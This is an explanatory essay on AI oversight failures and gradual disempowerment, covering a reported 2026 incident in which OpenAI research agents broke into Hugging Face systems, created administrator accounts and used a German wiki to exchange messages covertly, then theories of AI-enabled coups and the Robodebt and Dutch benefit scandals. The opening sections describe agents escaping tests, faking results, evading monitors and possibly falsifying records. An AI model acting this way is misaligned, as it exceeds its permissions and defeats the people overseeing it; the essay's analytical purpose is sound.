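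OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitoring already existed in July, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests. This suggests the failure was partly due to gaps in where OpenAI used its monitoring, which are easier to fix than the lack of a working method. But OpenAI has used its knowledge of the attack to improve the monitoring, so detecting the same attack afterwards is a fairly easy test.

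OpenAI could shut down any model it knew to be misbehaving, but its repairs were less reliable, and it had not shown that it could contain the next model. The September incident came after weeks of work on security. Shutting down a model also does not remove what its agents have left in other systems. On 19 July, before OpenAI had shut down the research model, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began to rebuild the affected cluster.

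The pauses may seem less hopeful given that the companies themselves chose when to pause, how much to pause, when to resume and what to tell the public. Nolan reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about an earlier incident in which its agents had taken over a German website to exchange messages.

Competition makes such decisions harder, because a company that expects rivals to build the same systems soon has a reason to keep its pauses short. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI explained the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of urgency and the need to prepare for similar development elsewhere.

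In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs how it develops and releases models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody has such a lead in a close race, so the commitment no longer applies when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

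Anthropic paused some of its training in August even though no pledge required it. This counts against the view that competition makes every pause impossible. However, a company gives up much less by stopping part of its training for a few weeks than by halting development until the safeguards are ready, which might take years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed competition in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Coordination is harder because rivals must agree to it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown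 was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

People could still stop these systems, but they did so late and on their own terms. Governments could address part of this problem with laws. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A duty to report would have shortened the 29 days or more between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 55 days before that, when the company apparently did not know about the breach.

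### More capable systems

Neither reading can show what would happen with systems much more capable than those of 2026. The agents in July discussed their plans at length in messages that people could later read. A more capable system might reveal less, or falsify its records well enough to mislead investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, but that count would not include any incident that went undetected.

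The failures of 2026 do not show that more capable systems will escape permanently. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards. When it repeated them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. More capable models may also be better at monitoring other models.

Shutting these systems down also caused little disruption. OpenAI used the research model only for internal work, so ending it delayed some research but didn't interrupt service to customers. The same decision would be much harder if hospitals or benefit offices relied on the model every day.

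OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down its agents in the most serious cases without waiting for a person. This would help with agents that act faster than people can respond, since even 30 minutes may be too long. But the company would then rely on one automated system to stop another, and staff would need a way to notice if the shutdown software failed.

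## The argument that automated states stop depending on their citizens

A government whose tax offices, courts and police ran on AI would find it much harder to shut its systems down than OpenAI did in July 2026, and might have less reason to try. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them, and that AI could end this dependence. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or an AI system that seeks power.

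### Why states need people

Citizens influence a state on purpose when they vote, protest or complain. They also influence it without trying, because they do its work, pay its taxes and fight its wars. A government that treats them badly enough loses some of the labour, taxes or soldiers it needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

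This argument draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their populations as they came to depend on them. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced.

Suppose a government orders the police to clear a square of people protesting against a cut in pensions. Some of the officers have parents who live on those pensions. If enough officers call in sick, the government has to negotiate, even without a vote or a court ruling. Dictators face a weaker version of the same limit because they need people to staff the secret police.

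### How AI would weaken the need

If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, they would also generate most of the income a state could tax. Educating citizens and keeping them healthy would then add little to tax revenue. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government keep order with fewer officers who might refuse commands. AI systems could also draft laws, interpret them and apply them to individuals, which would remove the discretion officials now use when a rule produces an absurd result.

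Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why governments would make these changes anyway. A state that relied on slower human staff might fall behind its rivals. AI could handle cases faster and eventually more cheaply. And AI officials, if the government controlled them, would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or defy orders on grounds of conscience, so a minister who replaces staff to reduce corruption may also remove officials who act on principle.

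The most doubtful step in the argument is that a state that needs people less will serve them less. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. In principle, a state could treat everyone this way. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that the vote would become less secure, because a government that no longer needs people's taxes or cooperation loses less by taking away their rights. If so, retired people are safe partly because the workers, soldiers and officials around them would resist a government that cancelled an election. This is plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* is a position paper, written to defend a view, and it supports the claim with historical examples rather than a test.

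### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less influence. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. A woman with arthritis might get her parking permit in two minutes, but if she thought the rules unfairly excluded her neighbour, she might find nobody who could explain or change them.

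In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet basic needs. The state might pursue its own survival and treat its citizens as a risk to manage. Its laws might become so complex that nobody could follow them without an AI system's help, and officials might cut people out of decisions for causing delays or errors.

It is much easier to imagine ordinary decisions leading to relative disempowerment, because most people could be better off at each stage than before. Absolute disempowerment requires a further explanation of why a state that can easily afford to look after its citizens would stop doing so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and that states that spent resources on their people might lose out to rival states. The strength of these pressures is one of the main points on which critics disagree with them.

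### How the economy and culture affect the state

One part of society might be able to correct for problems in another. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could work for a time, but they point out that it would change who depends on whom. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, so the government has needed workers who earn. Under the new arrangement, the government would no longer need citizens' work, but they would need its payments, which it could threaten to cut if they opposed it.

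Companies could add to the pressure by spending more on lobbying against limits on AI as they earned more from it, as tobacco companies once did against limits on smoking. Culture might not counter this pressure if AI systems produced most of the news and entertainment. A government could regulate that content to protect people from manipulation, but that would give it more power over what they knew. It could instead give voters more direct power, which would make the state more vulnerable to whoever was manipulating them.

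Kulveit and colleagues describe these connections as "agnostic to human values", meaning that they can spread harm from one part of society to another as easily as benefits. So they can also help one part of society correct another. A government that still answered to voters could break up a company with too much influence, and an independent press could expose a minister who misused AI. The analysis shows only that checks and balances could fail together.

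### What oil states show

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and have little need to tax their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a state can become less dependent on its people. Political scientists have studied the effect for decades as part of the "resource curse", the idea that natural wealth can harm a country's politics and economy.

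Michael Ross tested the political part in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income. He found some support for the explanations that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy and that oil pays for stronger security forces.

Comparing countries can mislead, however, because many oil producers may have been authoritarian for other reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect should appear only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the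 profits, and their results matched this prediction.

The research moderately supports the claim that oil income helps authoritarian governments stay in power. The evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is weaker. Venezuela may be an example, but oil was only one of several causes of its decline.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil fields in 1969, long after it had become a democracy. The state saves its oil income in a fund, a budget rule guides how much of the fund governments spend each year, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. This suggests that a state with strong institutions can receive large revenues that its citizens did not earn and still answer to them. Democracies adopting AI today also have such institutions.

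But Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, police officers and soldiers, and to run the oil platforms. Oil replaced part of the state's tax revenue and almost nothing else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a technology that could replace the workers as well. Norway's success therefore can't show what would happen if a state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour. The United Arab Emirates, which has oil revenue and plans to run half of its government on AI agents, may eventually provide a closer test.

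The Gulf states complicate the theory in another way, because they depend heavily on people who have very little influence over them. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and Kuwait, but they cannot vote and can be deported. Being needed seems to protect people only if they can withhold what the state needs without losing more than the state does.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) apply the oil comparison to tax policy in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services for their citizens. People who live comfortably but have little say over their government are relatively disempowered, so the comparison supports the relative version of the theory better than the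 absolute one.

Oil income also differs from AI income in who receives it. An oil field stays in one country, and the government there can claim a share. An AI company can serve customers in a hundred countries and record its profits in one with low taxes. Many states might therefore get poorer as AI replaced their taxpayers. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

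maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1−α) / (1 + ε(1−α))

Here α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to taxes. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the state can raise at most about 46 per cent of GDP from labour if capital receives 40 per cent of income, and less than 10 per cent if capital receives 90 per cent.

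Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models that governments would collect where the customer is. At a rate of 10 per cent, a dollar's worth of tokens would bring in ten cents of tax. This would help countries that use AI but don't host the companies that make it. It would do less to restore citizens' influence, because if people paid for AI services out of an income from the state, the state would be collecting part of its own money.

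### How dependence on AI could grow

A state that stopped needing its citizens would still depend on the AI systems that had replaced them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how this dependence could reinforce itself. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

According to this argument, AI starts with emails and administrative tasks, then takes over whole projects and departments. As automated organisations work faster, others need AI to keep up with them. Suppose a planning office receives 200 objections a month, and residents start using AI to write them. Soon it receives 5,000, all long and well argued, and can't read them all without AI. When the office begins to answer within minutes, the residents' systems reply just as quickly, and officials could no longer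 take over the work, even for a day.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the next stage irreversible entanglement. People lose the skills they would need to take over from AI, and essential services rely on it so heavily that stopping it would cause a collapse. They compare this to the electricity grid, which a country can physically switch off but only by doing itself immense harm. Armed forces are under pressure from rivals to use AI, because an army without it would be outmatched. The whole process consists of decisions that each save some time or money, without anyone seizing power.

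The grid comparison also suggests a limit to the argument. People depend completely on electricity and still control the grid, because engineers understand it and governments regulate the companies that run it. Dependence makes a system hard to switch off, but people lose effective control only if they also lose the ability to understand and change it. Organisations can protect that ability. Airlines, for example, make pilots practise in simulators for failures that most of them will never meet. A planning office could likewise have its staff decide some cases by hand each month, although this costs money and could easily be cut from the budget.

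### The policy myopia model

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how quickly such skills would disappear. "Policy myopia" is the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible problems. Sahoo expects future AI systems to make this worse by directing attention to whatever provokes the strongest reaction. The argument continues as a chain:

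1. Governments feel pressure to respond quickly, and human deliberation looks like an expensive delay.
2. They delegate more decisions to AI.
3. Officials get less practice, and experts in long-term problems leave.
4. Nobody has the skill or standing to object when the AI is wrong, so governments delegate still more.

People keep their votes and formal authority throughout. Sahoo adds that official channels for objections could even speed up the process. A public register of complaints might reassure people that someone was considering their objections, even though AI systems reviewed the complaints and almost none succeeded.

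The model describes a government's capacity to contest AI decisions, C, with this equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions the government delegates. δ (delta) is the yearly loss of capacity from delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8 per cent, and α (alpha) is a further yearly loss of 9 per cent that applies only when the capacity goes unused. A government that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity every year and has about 6 per cent left after 15 years. In the simulations, governments pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss, they reach it in 40 or 50 years, and with faster rates, in 8 to 12.

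Sahoo finds a point of no return in every scenario and considers this result robust. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and changing the rates only changes how fast it falls. Because the model rules out recovery from the start, its results are not evidence that governments cannot recover.

The data are also unreliable. Sahoo cites an article titled *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* to support the rates at which people lose complex skills. A case study of the American federal budget reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that the $92 billion was about 52 per cent of all federal spending. The government spent more than $6 trillion that year, so $92 billion was less than 2 per cent. Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about AI, which did not decide the federal budget in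 those years.

The chain is still worth taking seriously because an investigator could look for each link in a particular office. The suggested indicators include how long experts stay in their posts and how often people challenge an AI recommendation. Challenges might become rare because staff had given up or because the recommendations had improved, so that indicator would need careful interpretation.

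### Control by a few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from almost the same premise, that a ruler's need for human cooperation protects everyone else, but they reach a different conclusion. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep things running, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems did this work, a few people could seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

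They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that stays hidden until the government has installed them in its armed forces. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

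| | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the state's work | AI systems | AI systems |
| Who sets the goals | nobody in particular, as institutions follow their incentives | a leader or a small group |
| Who can stop it | perhaps nobody, once people have lost the skills and the influence | the people in command, who do not want to |
| What restoring control would take | rebuilding skills and giving institutions a reason to answer to people | removing the rulers without soldiers or officials who could refuse their orders |

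Some remedies address both a coup and gradual disempowerment. Keeping people in the police and the civil service preserves skills and means that somebody can refuse an unlawful order. This safeguard is imperfect because people may also go along with unlawful policies, as many officials did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Other measures against a coup do little about gradual disempowerment. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, auditors could search models for secret loyalties, and several institutions could share access to the most capable systems. All of these measures could be in place while a state slowly stopped responding to its citizens, because that can happen without anyone breaking the law.

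The remedies for these two dangers conflict in one respect, so a government that worries about only one may make the other worse. Spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries makes a coup harder, since no group is far ahead of the others. But it also increases the competition that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, pushes institutions to hand decisions to AI. If only three companies built such systems, they could more easily agree to slow down, but it would also be easier for one of them to take over.

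Each danger could also make the other more likely. Jan Kulveit writes in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that gradual disempowerment increases the risk of coups. One reason would be that a government that has automated its police has already removed an obstacle for plotters. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that a coup would in turn make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust their systems and could no longer easily use people to check them.

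Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI income, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent individual citizens. They expect the limits to serve mainly as stopgaps, because any country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind one that didn't. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution either.

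### Objections and replies

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) is an early critique from *Marginal Revolution*, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. It questions whether humans were ever in control and points out that people were already copying advanced AI models very cheaply, so ownership of AI might be widely spread. It also observes that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite against anyone except serious criminals because people don't collude that well. It adds that Chinese and American AI systems also seem unlikely to collude against humanity.

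The part about collusion largely doesn't apply to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who say that disempowerment could result from institutions separately following their own incentives. If every employer replaces its staff to save money, the staff lose their influence without any agreement between employers. The observation about the lone individual is harder to answer. It suggests that people's safety depends less on how useful each of them is than on power being divided, and AI might leave power divided.

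*AI could strengthen the people it serves.* A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay argues this about corrigible AI, which accepts correction and acts as a part of its user. Such a system would be more like artificial legs, which let a person walk where she likes, than a sedan chair, in which others carry her. It could help a citizen understand a new tax law and organise her neighbours against it. Davidson's post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many problems of oversight could disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since human rulers are often selfish and incompetent.

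In the *Shell Games* essay, Kulveit replies that people will probably use an AI representative made by a large company or a government, rather than run a faithful one themselves, and that the maker's interests will shape what it does. For example, a benefit claimant's assistant might help her fill in the form perfectly but never suggest that she challenge the agency that pays for the assistant. This problem is serious but narrower than the one the original theory describes, and laws on who controls personal AI systems could reduce it.

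*Voters could keep legal power over the owners of AI.* Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he expects humans to keep owning the companies and machines. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. To keep citizens from depending on yearly payments from the state, he proposes that the state give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the income. A government could still confiscate the investments, but that would be more visible than lowering a payment.

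Kulveit calls arguments of this kind a shell game, because the hard part always moves elsewhere. If people lose economic power, the state is supposed to protect them, and if the state stops responding to them, culture or democratic tradition is supposed to keep it in check. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the same cause may weaken all these protections at once. The criticism is fair against someone who assumes that the state will stay responsive, but less fair against the investment proposal, which is meant to make people less dependent on the state while they still have the votes to demand it.

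*Some people would remain in charge.* Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could all lose power if their AI systems were well aligned. The systems could warn these leaders, who would be few enough to reach an agreement and would badly want one. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group. He also thinks that a slow process would leave time to respond. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

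Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, where people who rely on AI adopt beliefs that justify relying on it. They come to prefer systems that flatter them, and they take warnings as attacks. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to cooperate to change course, and many would deny that anything was wrong. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on such a scale.

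The dispute about whether the last few people stay in charge makes little practical difference to most citizens, who would lose their influence either way. It matters more to anyone designing safeguards, because courts or voters who act early enough might still restrain the members of a ruling group.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

Davidson complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* is too abstract to assess. He asks for examples of harmful things that institutions would have strong reasons to do, such as no longer producing food, and for estimates of how strong those reasons would be. The theory is also hard to test, because relative disempowerment would look like good government, with efficient services and regular elections. A supporter could therefore count almost any well-run automated state as an example of it.

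Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including the share of GDP that AI produces, the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and policymaking. They admit that researchers often lack an outside standard for judging how well a system serves people. Most of these indicators would also measure how much a state uses AI rather than whether its citizens have lost influence. Complex legislation may not even reflect AI use, since laws were growing longer well before anyone used AI to draft them.

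A better test would measure how responsive states are to their citizens. Researchers could compare similar democracies that automate at different speeds and see whether policy in the faster ones starts to respond less to changes in public opinion. They could also track how often appeals against automated decisions succeed and whether the agency then changes its rules. If responsiveness stayed the same after ten years of heavy automation, that would be evidence against the theory, though a defender might say the state still needed too many people for the effect to appear.

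Attempts at measurement since 2025 have fallen short of this. The results of Sahoo's model depend on its assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, is more empirical. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. This is useful evidence about individuals, and with enough users even a small share is a large number of people. But the study did not try to measure people's influence on their government, which they can lack even when their own judgement is intact.

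## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals over benefit payments show on a small scale how governments lost and regained control, though nobody can yet compare states that have automated most of their work with states that haven't. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. In the Netherlands, mostly in the 2010s, the tax office wrongly ordered many thousands of parents to repay their childcare benefits. Both governments eventually stopped these demands and paid compensation.

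Neither government had handed an office over to AI. Robodebt was simple data-matching software that compared two sets of income records and did some arithmetic. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who calls it "not technically an AI system". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found Robodebt's fixed rules "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch affair combined a harsh law, decisions by human officials and a model that scored applications for risk.

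### How averaging created a debt

Recipients of many Australian benefits report their income for each fortnight, and the more they earn in that fortnight, the less they receive. But the tax office only has a record of what each employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that sum evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

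Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. He spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits and truthfully reports that he has no income. His employer tells the tax office that it paid him A$13,000 that year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight, so he seems to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight he spent on benefits.

To see how this becomes a debt, suppose, in a simplified version of the real rates, that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. Someone earning A$500 a fortnight would be entitled to A$200 less, so the software calculates that the government overpaid him by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all. A 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to A$2,860, although he owes nothing.

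If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the same software would have spread the A$13,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging also gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But many people on benefits have casual or occasional work. The judge in the class action against the government, Murphy (2021), wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that this should have been obvious to the minister and senior officials. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, warned about averaging in 2017. He remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

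### Why recipients had to prove their innocence

The Australian government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officials examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for pay details.

Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old pace, officials would have needed about 43 years to examine them, so the expected savings depended on leaving the officials out. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how recipients took over the officials' work. A letter told recipients to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce enough evidence, the software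 used the average.

The evidence was often hard to find. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website.

Many people never saw a letter because it went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected most people to receive a debt by default. Answering honestly could also lead to a false debt. The warehouse worker might log in, see that his employer had paid him A$13,000 that year, and correctly confirm it. The software would then average the figure. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging,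 or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Whoever claims a debt usually has to prove it. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that Robodebt in effect moved this burden from the benefits agency to the recipients. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people during the online phase. An official who had looked at the warehouse worker's file might have noticed that he began claiming benefits the week after his job ended.

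By Murphy's figures, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion and A$746 million. Press reports often give A$1.7 billion without explaining that this is the amount demanded, more than twice the amount collected. The government had, by coincidence, also expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that included Robodebt.

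### Five years of warnings

In late 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, described the planned scheme to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Lawyers at Social Services gave the first warning that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the scheme would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Cabinet ministers approved it on 25 March.

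The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined how this happened. It found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

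The scheme began with a limited release to about 1,000 people, and in September 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. By December newspapers were running many stories about obviously wrong debts, and a national welfare organisation had written to the minister to explain the error. When the Ombudsman investigated, Social Services first sent him a new legal opinion supporting averaging but did not include the 2014 advice against it. He pressed for the earlier advice, and officials sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 he concluded that the system's rules followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

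Murphy counts about 29 decisions up to the end of May 2017 in which the tribunal that heard benefit recipients' appeals rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Human Services corrected each of those cases and kept using the same calculation for everyone else. It could have appealed and had a court settle the question, but it didn't. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so recipients would not learn that others had won with the same argument.

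One weakness of relying on appeals to control an automated system is that a successful appeal normally cancels one decision and leaves the rule that produced it in place. If software makes 20,000 demands a week and a tribunal overturns one a week, the office can comply with every ruling with little effect on its operations.

In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. By then, tribunal members, journalists, welfare groups and the department's own lawyers had also given warnings. Like the law firm, they had no power to order a halt.

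### How Robodebt ended

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, who had both received debts, sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019. The government recalculated Masterton's debt as zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling. But its lawyers asked the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, for an opinion, and he said in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone. Eight days later, the government accepted a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

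The government could stop as soon as it decided to, because the software could not prevent a shutdown and nobody depended on it. Benefits still went out every fortnight. The online system worked so badly that the department had already hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it still used the older method of asking for payslips with people who replied.

Refunding people took longer. The government announced refunds in May 2020 and began paying them in late July. It had refunded A$707.9 million by the time it settled the class action, and the settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021, added A$112 million. At that point Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

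The Royal Commission changed that by publishing thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. In June 2026 another judge set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). He expected the last payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. He also wrote that many documented deaths were connected with Robodebt demands, and the new settlement includes compensation for some bereaved relatives.

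The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules their software applies, and that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings on benefits. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and one of the first lawyers to criticise averaging in print, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

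One of those reasons may be that savings were easy to promise and the people who paid for them had little influence. The governing parties won the May 2019 national election while the scheme was still running. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that elections alone protect people poorly, although human officials did not restrain the state here either.

### The Dutch affair

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, the tax office held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share lost the entire benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could prove only €900 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The office also judged that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay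 in instalments.

The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases, made the problem worse when it should have corrected it. It upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, so parents who appealed usually lost. Dutch officials could therefore cite court rulings in their defence, whereas Australian officials had ignored a tribunal that understood the problem.

Much of the harm came from a team that the Dutch tax office set up in 2013 to find organised fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, the office could stop payments to all of the agency's customers before examining their cases. It did this in 2014 to families who used an agency in Eindhoven. In August 2017 the national ombudsman concluded that the office had treated 232 of these families far too harshly and recommended compensation.

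The tax office also used a risk model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that from 2016 to 2018 the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of the scores. They were supposed to check the model's work, but without an explanation they could only look for something wrong in the application.

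In a commentary on the United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents in government, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 Dutch families in 2021. The accusations were made much earlier, and 2021 was the year the Dutch government resigned over them. The commentary also gives the model too large a role. A high score led to a review, but officials decided whether to stop the benefit, and under their reading of the law, small gaps in the paperwork led to huge debts. Many families got into trouble through the fraud team's investigations. Nobody has established how many would have avoided it without the model.

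The number of victims depends on the date of the count and who qualified as a victim. By 2025, the Dutch government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, after examining many more applications. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care. Some of these children might have gone into care anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many placements the debts caused.

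As in Australia, people inside the government knew early that something was wrong. In March 2017, a lawyer at the tax office advised that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her memo did not become public until 2020. Meanwhile, a lawyer for some of the parents kept bringing cases, members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered more documents.

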